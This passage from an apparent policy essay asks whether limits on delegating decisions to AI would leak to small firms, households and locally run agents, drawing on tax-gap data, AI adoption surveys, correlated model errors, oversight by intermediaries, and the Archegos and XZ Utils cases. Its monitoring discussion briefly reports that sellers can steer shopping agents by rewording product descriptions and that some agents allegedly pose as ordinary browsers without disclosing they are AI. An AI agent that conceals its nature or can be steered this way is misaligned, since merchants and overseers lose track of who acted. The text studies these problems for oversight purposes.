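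Outsourcing also removes most of the obstacles that slow small competitors down. A contractor working for an insurer needs only AI and a contract, because the insurer supplies the insurance licence, the reserves and the public reputation. Contractors can therefore probably expand much faster than small competitors, even in industries where those competitors could not expand quickly.

Large groups may not need an outside contractor to get around a limit. In preliminary work on banks that had both a regulated British subsidiary and an unregulated branch, Aiyar and colleagues found signs that the group moved loans between them when the subsidiary's requirement changed. The shift was larger than between unrelated banks. A company could similarly move its decisions to a small affiliate.

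A large firm barred from delegating to AI could also invest in small firms that delegate. Similarly, big American banks have given up much of the mortgage market but lend heavily to the kinds of firm that took it over. Richardson reports that bank lending to financial institutions that don't take deposits, which is how banks fund mortgage companies, rose from $417 billion in 2018 to $1.4 trillion.

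Outsourcing to a contractor is probably the easiest of these forms of leakage for lawmakers to stop. They can apply the limit to whoever is answerable for the decision, so the insurer must show that a person approved the claim even if the contractor assessed it. Inspectors can identify the contractor from the insurer's contract and invoices, and the insurer can demand access to the contractor's records as a condition of the work. Enforcement becomes harder if the contractor hires subcontractors, or if the insurer buys a finished product such as a risk score and treats its own use of the score as the decision.

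### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

An episode in China in March 2026 resembles a limit that applies only to large organizations. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger developed OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, takes orders through messaging apps, and can clear an inbox or check its user in for a flight. Chinese users took it up so eagerly that they had a phrase for it, "raising lobsters", after its mascot.

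The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some notices banned certain employees from installing it, even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others only required prior approval. Some organizations had to report existing installations for security checks. The article relied on anonymous sources, and the ministry and the state-assets regulator did not immediately reply to questions.

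The account that state bodies and banks had to restrict OpenClaw is broadly right, but "ban" is too strong a word in many cases. The restrictions were meant to protect data, not to preserve human decision-making, and a bank that wanted to delegate could presumably still use other software.

Companies outside the state sector carried on, and Tencent, Alibaba and others launched their own versions of OpenClaw. Several local governments offered subsidies to businesses that built on it. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that one district of Shenzhen was consulting on grants of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) in the same week. A national agency advised ordinary users to grant the agent as few permissions as possible and not to disable its audit logs, but such advice is very hard to enforce on a private laptop. A state research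 institute also planned to begin trials of trustworthiness standards for agents in late March.

A month later the boom was still under way, according to China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026). Worldwide figures are also consistent with a boom. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet in late March. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that by May more than 360,000 people had starred, or bookmarked, the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, making it the site's sixth most popular.

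Neither number isolates China, and both are poor measures of use. A star takes one click. The 500,000 figure includes only copies that outsiders could reach, often because the owner had misconfigured them, so it would miss a correctly installed copy on a home computer. Private use in China very likely continues, but these figures can't show whether the notices caused any of it.

The fringe model also fits the episode badly because a ministry has no small competitors that could take its customers. If the ban pushed work elsewhere, it probably went to employees using the agent at home or on their own phones. The ban covered phones that used the office network, which suggests that some officials expected this, and one source told reporters that it extended to the families of military personnel. Surveys of workers elsewhere have found plenty of AI use that employers never introduced, so a limit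 on an organization may need to cover its employees' devices as well as its own.

### Whether the winners become visible

Supporters of the concentration claim can reply that leakage corrects itself, because a small firm that takes customers from large ones eventually becomes large too, with auditors and a place on the regulator's list. The mortgage market supports the part about growth. Quicken Loans, a shadow bank with an online application process, was the largest American home lender by 2017, as Seru notes. iEmergent (2026), a forecasting firm, finds that 18 of the 25 biggest lenders in 2025 were independent mortgage companies, and that 47 lenders of all kinds made half of the loans by value. Lending moved away from banks, but most of it did not go to tiny firms.

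The second half is less certain, because regulators can see a firm without having power over it. Shadow banks serviced 27% of federally backed mortgages in 2014 and 66% in 2024, yet The MortgagePoint reports that typically no federal authority monitors their safety and soundness. Two federal bodies watch their finances but don't thoroughly assess their funding risks. The Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that pushes banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods, still doesn't apply to the companies that make almost two thirds of home purchase loans.

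These gaps exist because the laws apply to banks, and a mortgage company doesn't become a bank by growing. A limit on delegation that applied to any firm above a certain revenue would have covered Quicken Loans once it grew past that threshold. The reply therefore works much better for limits based on size than for limits that name particular kinds of institution.

How long a winner takes to become visible also matters. Suppose an unrestricted fringe has 5% of a market and its output grows by 30% a year relative to its rivals'. The ratio of its output to theirs starts at 5 to 95, so it has to grow 19-fold before the two are equal, which takes ln 19 / ln 1.3, or about 11 years. The fringe reaches 10% of the market after three years and 20% after six. If the market's total size stays the same, the fringe supplies about 22% of everything sold over the 11 years.

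Growth could be faster or slower than that. If the fringe doubled its output relative to its rivals each year, it would need just over four years to reach half. American mortgage companies' loan numbers grew by only about 11% a year relative to banks' between 2018 and 2025, and a fringe growing at that rate would need 29 years. An authority that watches market shares would have time to respond in most of these cases, but before it did, large firms that had lost a tenth of their customers could start lobbying against the limit or quietly breaking it.

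An authority that watches only individual firms may be much slower to notice growth among many small firms than in one large one. In a market worth £10 billion a year, a single firm with 5% would have sales of £500 million, and auditors would probably be examining it from the start. If 500 firms shared that 5% equally, each would sell £1 million a year. If they grew by 30% a year while their large rivals' sales stayed flat, they would take more than ten years to reach £15 million each, which is one of the thresholds for a compulsory audit in Britain. By then they would together hold 44% of the market.

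## What many small delegations add up to, and who can see them

How much small firms like these would weaken a limit on delegation depends on how much small actors delegate in total, and on whether anyone besides an auditor can see what they do. Nobody has measured compliance with a limit on AI delegation. The best-measured parallel is tax compliance. Tax authorities also depend on large organizations for information about millions of people they will never visit.

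### The American tax gap

The tax gap is the difference between the tax that people and companies owe and the tax they pay on time. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) puts it at $696 billion out of $4.6 trillion owed, so taxpayers paid about 85% voluntarily and on time.

The table shows how strongly misreporting depends on third-party reporting.

| Who reports the income | Examples | Share misreported | Income tax lost, 2022 |
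|---|---|---|---|
| The payer, who also withholds tax | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| The payer, without withholding | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% | $22 billion |
| Almost nobody except the earner | Sole traders' profits, farm income, rents | 55% | $179 billion |

Individuals underreported $381 billion of income tax. Income with partial reporting, such as capital gains, accounts for $71 billion of that, and most of the rest comes from credits and deductions. Employers' reports are reliable partly because many of their staff know the true figures.

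The 55% applies to profit, so it does not mean that sole traders hide more than half of their takings. A plumber who takes $100,000 and has real costs of $60,000 should report a profit of $40,000. If he leaves out $10,000 of cash jobs and invents $12,000 of costs, he reports only $18,000. He has misreported 55% of his profit while hiding a tenth of his takings. Some sole traders also misreport by mistake.

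Small flows of income that no third party reports account for 47% of the income tax that individuals underreport, and non-farm sole traders alone account for $117 billion. Individuals also underreport $71 billion of self-employment tax, much of it on the same profits. An authority that looked only at employers and banks would miss much of this underreporting.

Yet the tax system still works. The $179 billion is under 4% of all the tax Americans owe, or about 5% with self-employment tax included. Most income passes through an employer, bank or pension fund that reports it. If people misreported 55% of their wages too, the loss on wages would grow from $9 billion to roughly half a trillion dollars, and overall compliance would drop to about three quarters. How well the parallel fits AI therefore depends on whether most small delegations also pass through someone who could report them.

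Large organizations are not always honest either. Corporations with at least $10 million in assets have plenty of accountants and records, and the IRS can audit them, yet it estimates that they underreport $25 billion of tax, compared with $19 billion for smaller corporations.

These estimates rest on old audits. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that the agency took most misreporting rates for individuals from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns and assumed that behaviour had not changed since. For large corporations, it used audits from 2005 to 2011. So the 85% figure has stayed steady partly because the method assumes steady behaviour. The estimates also leave out tax on illegal activities and cover digital assets poorly.

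Newer figures are scarce. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, criticizes the IRS for delaying an update due in autumn 2025, and EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) shows that it was still missing in mid-November 2026. The $606 billion is what remains of the 2022 gap after late payments and enforcement. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts losses from fraud alone at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, a wide range that suggests how hard hidden activity is to measure.

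Enforcement has also shrunk since 2022. According to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026), the IRS lost almost 10,000 audit and collection staff, and audit revenue fell by 35% in fiscal 2025, to $6.5 billion. Total federal tax payments still rose by 4.2%, to $5.3 trillion, which suggests that routine reporting and withholding bring in far more money than audits do. But a growing economy can hide a decline in honest reporting for a while, and audits also deter cheating by people who are never audited.

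### Whether 85% would be enough

A government can run on 85% of the tax it is owed. Every missing dollar costs it about the same, and it can make up the shortfall by raising rates about 18%. A society could likewise accept some hidden delegation and set stricter limits for the organizations it can see, though stricter limits would also increase leakage.

Human influence might instead collapse below some threshold. A strike fails once the employer can replace enough of the strikers, even if it could never replace the rest. A bank closes a branch when too few people visit it, even if some customers still prefer to talk to a person.

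Suppose large organizations make 60% of an economy's decisions, everyone else makes 40%, and a law forbids both to delegate decisions to AI. If they break the law at the rates in the tax figures, large organizations delegate 1% of their decisions and everyone else delegates 55%, so AI makes 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 55% = 22.6% of all decisions. If harm grows in proportion to delegation, the law has prevented more than three quarters of the harm that full delegation would cause. If people instead lose control once AI's share of decisions reaches some threshold, the law fails if that threshold is 20% and succeeds if it is 30%.

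Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it would be. Some of the mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe seem gradual, such as a government's shrinking dependence on taxes from workers. Others could have a tipping point. For example, if enough young people stop training for a trade, after some years there may be too few experienced people left to teach it.

Some buyers influence prices more than others. A few careful shoppers can keep a shop's prices down for everybody, since the shop usually charges all its customers the same. Human choices could therefore still influence prices even if most people delegated their shopping. But AI agents could also become the careful shoppers. Shops would then set prices in response to agents, and people's choices might hardly affect prices even if people still made most purchases.

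Lost control may also be harder to recover than lost revenue. The IRS expects to collect about $90 billion of the 2022 tax gap eventually, since taxpayers can still pay what they owe three years late. A company that has employed no loan officers for ten years cannot regain their judgement as easily.

Revenue seems the better model for most of the economy today. Delegation is still rare, and governments and firms need workers in almost every field, so a moderate amount of hidden delegation would weaken people's position without ending it. Particular trades and markets could reach a tipping point much earlier, and an authority that relied on a single national percentage would not notice.

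### What small firms do with AI

Many small firms use AI, but few seem to delegate much to it. In an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey described by the Tribune, 86% of 2,473 small business owners said they used AI. All were alumni of the bank's training programme for entrepreneurs, so they are probably keener and better informed than most owners. In the Census Bureau's far larger survey, only a little over a fifth of firms with fewer than 20 employees reported using AI.

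Results from other surveys vary widely between those two figures. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of small firms in a 2024 credit survey either used AI or planned to. Entnerd's *OECD Study* (2026) gives 61% for a survey across 12 countries. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) describes that survey's sample as non-representative, with just over 2,000 firms.

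The results are more consistent when the questions are closer to delegation. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 18% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey used agentic AI. That is about 15% of all the owners surveyed, and the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. An owner who uses an agent may also check everything it does.

The US Chamber of Commerce Foundation surveyed workers rather than owners. MHL News reports that half of the workers at small businesses used AI, and 6% of those users automated workflows with minimal human involvement. This implies that about 3% of small-business workers delegate in roughly the sense that matters here. By contrast, 64% of the users mainly wanted help with their own drafting, summarizing and brainstorming.

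Small-business owners have reasons to limit what they delegate to AI. In a July 2026 survey described in Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026), 43% of about 700 owners trusted AI to handle important tasks, and 60% worried about privacy and security. The OECD survey classifies 76% of AI-using firms as novices that rely on simple tools for isolated purposes.

Small firms are starting to use AI for work closer to their main decisions. In the Goldman Sachs survey, the share of AI users who applied it to financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. If an AI's sales forecasts are usually right, a busy owner may stop reading them closely and in effect let the AI decide how much stock to buy, and no survey question would register the change.

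Small firms also keep little track of their AI use. About 74% of the AI-using owners had no formal policy on how employees could use it. This means less in a firm of three people, where the owner may simply tell employees the rules, than in a firm of 80. In the Chamber's survey, 19% of workers said employees had mostly driven adoption by trying tools on their own, and 11% said the organization had directed it. Where employees adopt tools on their own, the owner might unknowingly give an inspector a wrong answer about what the firm delegates.

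Use of agents could spread quickly when a product makes them easy to use. In July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that plans and completes tasks. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026) reports that weekly active use of OpenAI's agents among small and medium-sized firms in the European Union grew more than eightfold between early May and 5 October. Use therefore doubled about every seven weeks, but growth after a launch rarely continues at the same pace, and an eightfold rise from a very low base can leave most firms without an agent.

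OpenAI also found that agents produced 55% of the output tokens of its business customers in the EU. TechRadar's *'The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic'* points out that this is a share of tokens, not of companies. The figure probably overstates agents' share of tasks, because an agent working through a long task produces much more text than a chatbot answering a question.

Small American firms would have to delegate about twice as intensively as large ones to match their total. These surveys don't measure intensity by firm size, but small firms seem unlikely to delegate that intensively on average when so few of them automate anything without supervision.

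### Households that delegate their shopping

Firm surveys leave out households, whose spending makes up around 70% of US GDP. If agents chose a tenth of what households buy, they would direct spending worth about 7% of GDP, even if no large organization delegated anything. Official statistics on consumer spending record what people bought and what they paid, so they would not show that agents had made the choices.

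Agents can't redirect all of that spending. A family rarely moves just because another home is slightly cheaper, and a patient usually goes to the hospital that the doctor or insurer suggests. Groceries, clothes, flights, insurance and electricity contracts are easier to switch. People often stay with an insurer or electricity supplier because comparing offers is dull, so an agent might change more there than in a supermarket, where people already compare prices.

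Household agents could also push large sellers to delegate more. A supermarket's managers can review prices weekly if shoppers take a week to notice that a rival's coffee is cheaper, but if a million agents switched to the rival within minutes, the supermarket might have to let software set prices without the managers' approval.

Whether people lose influence this way depends on how they instruct their agents. Kulveit and colleagues count consumer choice among the ways people steer the economy. An agent might strengthen it, because someone who wants to boycott a company could say so once and let the agent check every label. But many people will probably say only "buy the usual things" or "find a good one", so what counts as "good" will depend on the model's own habits.

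These habits can be odd. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had agents based on several leading models buy products in a mock online shop. They randomly varied prices, ratings, labels and page positions to measure the effect of each. All the models favoured products in the top row, though different models favoured different columns. The agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to choose those that the platform endorsed. Sellers could also gain substantial market share by slightly changing a product description to suit the agents.

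A test in a mock shop can't show how much real households delegate, and the available figures on individuals concern other kinds of work. Fewer than 1% of OpenAI's individual users had recently used Codex, its agent for software tasks, but Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produced 16.5% of individuals' output tokens. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of individual Codex users who aren't developers grew 137-fold after August 2025. The Next Web (2026) cautions that all such figures come from OpenAI, which profits when people believe that agents are spreading.

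### When many users rely on the same model

Millions of separate choices usually average out. Suppose ten million households each ask an agent to pick an electricity supplier, and each agent has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the best one. If the agents err independently, about 500,000 of them will make this mistake, and the total will rarely be off by more than about 1,400. The supplier loses some customers but can plan for the loss.

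If all the agents run the same model and see the same information, they may all make the same mistake. The supplier then has a 95% chance of losing no households and a 5% chance of losing all ten million. The average loss is still 500,000, but the worst case would bankrupt the company.

Most real cases would lie between these two. If *p* is each agent's chance of error, *N* the number of agents and ρ the correlation between any two agents' errors, the standard deviation of the share that errs is:

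√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*] )

The standard deviation is about 690 households if errors are independent (ρ = 0), but about 690,000 if the correlation is only 0.1. Adding more households hardly reduces this, because the term with *N* is already close to zero. Even weak correlation can therefore make many small delegations behave like one large one.

Households could use models from different companies, but this may help less than expected because different models can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third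 of the time.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more correlated errors. But the larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. If this continues, competition between developers will give households less protection as models improve, although better models make fewer mistakes in total.

The 60% describes how two models answer when both are wrong. It differs from the ρ in the formula, which also depends on how often they are wrong at the same time. Both people and models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Human shoppers see the same advertisements and tend to click on the first few search results, so their errors are not independent either. The models' shared errors should therefore be compared with those of human shoppers, which neither experiment did for real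 purchases.

Shared models support the concentration claim in one respect. If ten million households rely on a single model, an inspector can look for their common errors without visiting them, by testing the model in a mock shop, as Allouah and colleagues did. She can then ask the developer, which is likely to be a large company with lawyers and records, to correct the model. Such tests would miss errors that depend on a household's own instructions or on a product description that a seller has just written. They also wouldn't measure how much the households delegate, which someone would have to learn from the companies that handle their requests and payments.

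### What intermediaries can see

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, is the standard treatment of this problem. It defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, where, why and how, and examines three ways to get it. An agent identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and can show which agent it is and who is responsible for it. Real-time monitoring lets a company notice and stop a harmful action while it happens, and an activity log lets someone reconstruct it later.

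A company that runs agents for its customers can do all of this itself. For people who run agents on their own, Chan and colleagues suggest that the firms supplying computing power, tools and services could step in. Several kinds of company might therefore do for delegation what employers and banks do for income.

| Intermediary | What it can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The account, the requests, and the model's answers and attempted actions | Whether a person checks the result elsewhere |
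| Cloud firm | Who rents the machines, for how long and at what cost | What the model on them does |
| Business software company | What its built-in AI does and which approvals the customer has switched on | Work outside its own product |
| Bank or card network | Who pays whom, how much and when | Who or what chose the purchase |
| Marketplace | The items, the price and the buyer's account | Whether the buyer's account belongs to a person or an agent |

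Suppose a café owner lets an agent reorder coffee. The model provider sees the agent compare three wholesalers and send an order for €400. The wholesaler sees an order from a longtime customer, and the bank sees the payment. None of them can tell whether the owner read the order before the agent sent it.

Model providers have the best view of small delegations. OpenAI could count weekly users of its agents in every EU country and break them down by customer size, which statistical offices would need a large survey to estimate. But according to Adnkronos' *IA agentica nell'Unione Europea, crescono le PMI* (2026), OpenAI counts an organization as small if it has up to 200 associated users, so a manufacturer with 5,000 workers and 150 ChatGPT accounts could count as a small business. An authority would have to match the accounts with company registers before using such data to enforce a size-based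 limit.

Banks see much less. Chase found that about 16% of its small business customers paid for AI tools with a Chase business credit card in July 2026, although 83% of the owners in its survey said they used AI. Some owners in the survey don't bank with Chase, so the gap is only a rough guide to what a bank misses. It probably exists because some owners pay with personal cards, many use free versions, and others use AI that comes inside software they already had. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 73% of AI users paid nothing or less than $100 a month.

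AI use is particularly hard to trace when the AI is inside other software, such as a bookkeeping program. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 54% of the AI users had AI of this kind. If the bookkeeping company buys the model from a provider, the provider sees one very large customer, and only the bookkeeping company knows which plumber or dentist made each request.

Marketplaces may not recognize an agent that doesn't identify itself. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the shopping agent in its Comet browser, alleging that the agent passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that most had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Even a marketplace as large as Amazon may therefore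 not know how many of its orders come from AI agents.

As a remedy, Chan, Wei and colleagues propose in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) shared systems that tie an agent's actions to a person or company, much as a number plate ties a car to its owner. If the café's agent attached the same identifier to its order and its payment, the wholesaler and the bank would both know that an agent had acted, and an authority could match their records. Businesses may adopt such identifiers for their own reasons, such as knowing whom to hold responsible if an agent orders 400 sacks by mistake.

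Employers must report each employee's wages to the IRS by name, but model providers generally have no comparable duty to report what their customers delegate, even when they can see it. To create one, lawmakers would first have to decide what the report should contain. Wages in dollars are comparable across firms, but it is much less clear how to count delegated decisions, since one customer might ask an AI to sort a thousand letters and another might ask it to sign a lease.

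Reporting on agents would also intrude much further into private life than reporting wages does, because an agent's log could contain a family's debts, illnesses and quarrels. Chan and colleagues warn that collecting such information could concentrate power in the companies or governments that hold it. Giving the state a record of everyone's shopping would conflict with the purpose of a limit meant to preserve people's influence over the state.

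An authority could use totals, without users' names, to tell whether small delegations are approaching a worrying level. It could require the largest providers to publish figures like OpenAI's and let auditors check them, since companies also use these figures as advertising. Once it knew the size of the problem, the authority could decide whether it needs to monitor individual users at all.

### Agents that run on the user's own machine

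Some AI use never reaches a model provider, but only when the user runs an open-weight model on their own hardware as well as the agent. Many OpenClaw users, for example, connect the agent to a model on a provider's servers, so the provider receives every request the agent sends to the model.

Even a fully local agent leaves traces when it deals with other people. If the café's agent ran on a computer under the counter, the wholesaler would still have a record of the order and the bank would still have a record of the payment. The owner could switch off an agent's identifier, so it would help less unless wholesalers or banks refused orders without one. Even then, the refusal would not stop an agent that passed for a human customer.

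Delegated work that stays inside a household or firm can be completely invisible to outsiders. An agent running on a local computer might discard job applications, decide which customers get a reply, or choose which tenant gets a repair first. The applicants see only that nobody answered, which was already common before AI. These decisions involve no payment or marketplace, and the computer's owner controls the only log.

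Nobody has a good estimate of how much AI use is local. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that about 175,000 computers in 130 countries exposed Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, to the internet. The count leaves out computers whose owners properly configured Ollama to keep it off the public internet, and it includes rented servers, which a cloud firm can see. The true number could easily be many times higher and still be small next to the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT.

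Small firms' reports of the tools they use also support this. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86% of AI users relied on chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on their providers' servers. Only 12% had custom-built AI, the category most likely to include local models, and much of that probably runs on a provider's servers too.

If a tenth of small delegations ran locally and half of those involved no outside transaction, about 5% would leave no record with any intermediary. Both fractions are guesses, but an authority that only wanted a national total could tolerate an error of that size. It would have more trouble if it used providers' records to punish people. Most users today have no reason to hide their delegations, so they choose whatever is convenient, usually a provider's chatbot. If those records could lead to a fine, users could buy a suitable computer and run a downloaded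 model instead.

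## Whether a few small actors could matter as much as large organizations

An authority can tolerate some hidden delegation if each case has little effect on anyone else. On the capable-few view, it can't assume this, because one small actor might have as much effect as a large organization. Economists' standard estimate of how much a single firm affects the whole economy doesn't depend on how many people the firm employs.

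### How far one firm moves an economy

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem about economies with efficient markets. If one firm's productivity changes slightly, total output changes by:

Domar weight × percentage change in the firm's productivity

A firm's Domar weight is its sales divided by GDP. The sales figure includes the part that goes to suppliers, because a more productive firm saves on materials as well as labour.

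Suppose a firm sells $2 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy, which gives it a Domar weight of 0.0067%. If it loses half its productivity, output falls by about 0.003%, or $1 billion. The loss is the same whether the firm has ten employees or 10,000. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives the example of a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending. If it becomes 10% less productive, output falls by 2%. The theorem describes the long run, after everyone has adjusted, so a sudden failure could do more damage in the weeks before customers find another supplier.

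Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, asked whether fluctuations in individual firms can explain those of a whole economy. They couldn't if all firms were the same size. A typical large firm's sales vary by about 12% a year for reasons specific to that firm. In an economy of a million equal firms, good and bad years would mostly cancel out, and total output would vary by only 12% / √1,000,000, or 0.012%, compared with an actual figure of around 1%.

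But real firms are extremely unequal in size, and small firms' gains and losses don't cancel out those of a very large firm. The variation is therefore 12% multiplied by the square root of the sum of all firms' squared sales shares. Gabaix estimates this square root at 5.3% for the United States in 2008, which gives a variation of 0.63%. The country had millions of firms, but an economy of about 356 equal firms would vary as much. He argues that familiar amplifying mechanisms can turn 0.63% into swings of the size that economists observe.

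He also tested the idea on the 100 largest American firms, whose combined sales averaged 29% of GDP. He took the part of each firm's growth that it didn't share with the others, weighted it by the firm's sales relative to GDP, and added up the results. The total explained about a third of the variation in the country's growth.

This favours the concentration claim. If the mistakes and successes of 100 companies account for that much, an authority that examined what those companies delegate would cover a good part of what can go wrong. But the size of the effect is disputed. *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2026) finds that firms' individual shocks cause about a tenth as much variation if the economy takes time to adjust, because old and new shocks overlap and dampen each other. That would make large firms less important than Gabaix believed without making small ones more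 important.

Small firms' shocks cancel out less if many of the firms rely on the same AI model, just as shopping agents' errors do.

### Inputs that are hard to replace

A large setback to American electricity production could cost the country more than an equal setback to Walmart, even though each has sales of roughly 4% of GDP. Hulten's theorem implies that the losses would be equal, but *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that the theorem is exact only for tiny changes. When something essential becomes scarce, its price can rise so steeply that people spend more on it in total, so its Domar weight (its sales as a share of GDP) grows while the shortage lasts. Using the average of the weights before and after the shock gives a better approximation of the loss.

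They apply this to the oil crises of the 1970s. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, and they estimate that production fell 13% below its trend. Using oil's 1972 share as the weight, the loss of world output is 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23%. Using the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7%, the loss is 0.61%, almost three times as much. In their model of the American economy, a large negative shock to oil and gas does more damage than the same shock to retail, even though the two industries have similar sales.

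This result supports the rival view in principle, since it means sales can badly understate an actor's importance. But 0.003% is still tiny when tripled. For the $2 billion firm to lower output by 1% when it loses half its productivity, its weight would have to average 2%, which means rising to about 4% after the loss. Its customers would have to go from paying it $2 billion a year to $1.2 trillion. The approximation is crude for so large a shock, but it gives an idea of how badly customers would have to need what the firm sells.

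Baqaee and Farhi also point out that firms within an industry can usually replace each other, though industries rarely can. This counts against the rival view. If one bakery closes, people buy bread from another, so losing a single firm tends to do *less* damage than Hulten's theorem predicts. A small actor can therefore have an outsized effect on output only if it is the sole source of something others can't do without.

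Debt may be another exception. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models an economy in which firms borrow and have incomplete information about coming shocks. In that economy, Hulten's theorem holds only if debt costs nothing in any sector, and a sector with a small Domar weight can significantly affect welfare. The result is theoretical and concerns whole sectors, but debt also explains how one small investment firm could cost some of the world's largest banks billions of dollars.

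### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was a New York family office, a firm that invests one family's money. It was exempt from registration as an investment adviser, and its founder, Bill Hwang, made all the investment decisions. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), Archegos had about $1.6 billion in capital in March 2020 and had used it to take on $10.2 billion in market exposure. A year later, it had over $36 billion in capital and over $160 billion in exposure.

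Archegos built most of this exposure with total return swaps. It put down a deposit, called margin, and a bank agreed to pay it any gains on a particular share and charge it for any losses. The bank usually bought the shares to protect itself. Investors must disclose a holding of more than 5% of a listed company, but the swaps let Archegos stay below that threshold. By late March 2021, its shares and swaps together were equivalent to more than half of the shares in the media company ViacomCBS.

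On 22 March ViacomCBS announced that it would sell new shares, and its share price fell for days. Other large Archegos holdings fell too. Credit Suisse had let Archegos open swaps with a margin of only 7.5%, so a 7.5% fall would wipe out the deposit on a new position. Archegos couldn't pay what its banks demanded and defaulted on 26 March. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. Nomura lost nearly $3 billion, according to The Trade's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse*. The judge who sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison for fraud and market manipulation estimated that up to nine institutions had lost over $9 billion (Fortune, 2024).

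All of these banks had auditors, regulators and risk departments, and Credit Suisse at least could see the danger in its own accounts. Its board commissioned an inquiry, and Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) sets out what the bank knew:

- By August 2020 its estimate of what it might lose if Archegos defaulted was nearly $530 million, and the limit was $20 million.
- Archegos also exceeded a separate limit based on a severe market crash. The bank responded by testing it against a milder "Bad Week", and Archegos exceeded the limit in that test as well.
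- In February 2021 the bank's software engineers calculated that its usual rules for other kinds of trade would require another $3 billion in margin. The head of the unit responsible asked for a gentler formula.
- In March, while Archegos was ignoring the gentler proposal, the bank paid it $2.4 billion of spare margin that it had asked to withdraw.

The inquiry concluded that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous". Credit Suisse didn't act on them largely because it feared losing Archegos as a client. When risk staff wanted another $1 billion in margin, the business side objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Archegos had earlier won its low margins by pointing out that another bank charged less. Competition can therefore weaken a bank's supervision of its clients, much as it draws customers away from a restricted firm.

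About a dozen firms traded with Archegos, but each knew little or nothing about its positions with the others, so no single bank could see the whole danger. *Founder And Head Of Archegos Capital Management Bill Hwang Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes how Archegos also repeatedly lied to banks about its portfolio, which induced them to keep lending.

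A regulator could have worked out Archegos's positions. Investment Executive reports that *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, found that regulators had been unable to identify the risks at the time because they lacked the relevant reporting requirements. Yet the researchers could trace Archegos's positions in individual shares afterwards, using swap data that European rules already required. The Bank of England now searches similar data for hidden borrowing. It receives about 100 million rows a day and has had to invest heavily in the staff and computers needed to use them.

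Archegos is strong evidence that a small actor can badly hurt much larger ones, but weaker evidence that one can significantly affect an economy. No general banking crisis followed, and the banks' $9 billion in losses was not $9 billion of lost output, since one trader's loss is often another's gain. The data on Archegos's swaps, like other counterparties' records, also wouldn't show whether a person or an AI agent had chosen the trades.

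### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free file-compression software included in most versions of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the maintenance. In 2022 he wrote on the project's public mailing list that the work was an unpaid hobby and that mental health problems had limited what he could do.

By then someone using the name Jia Tan had been sending in useful improvements for months. Nobody has publicly established who this was. Jia Tan gradually gained enough trust to publish new versions, and in February and March 2024 released two that contained a back door. On affected machines, it would have let anyone with the right key run commands through SSH, the service administrators use to log in remotely.

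Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, revealed the back door on 29 March 2024. While measuring the speed of database software, he noticed that logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than they should, and he traced the delay to the back door. The bad versions had reached test editions of Linux systems such as Debian and Fedora, but not the stable editions that most companies run.

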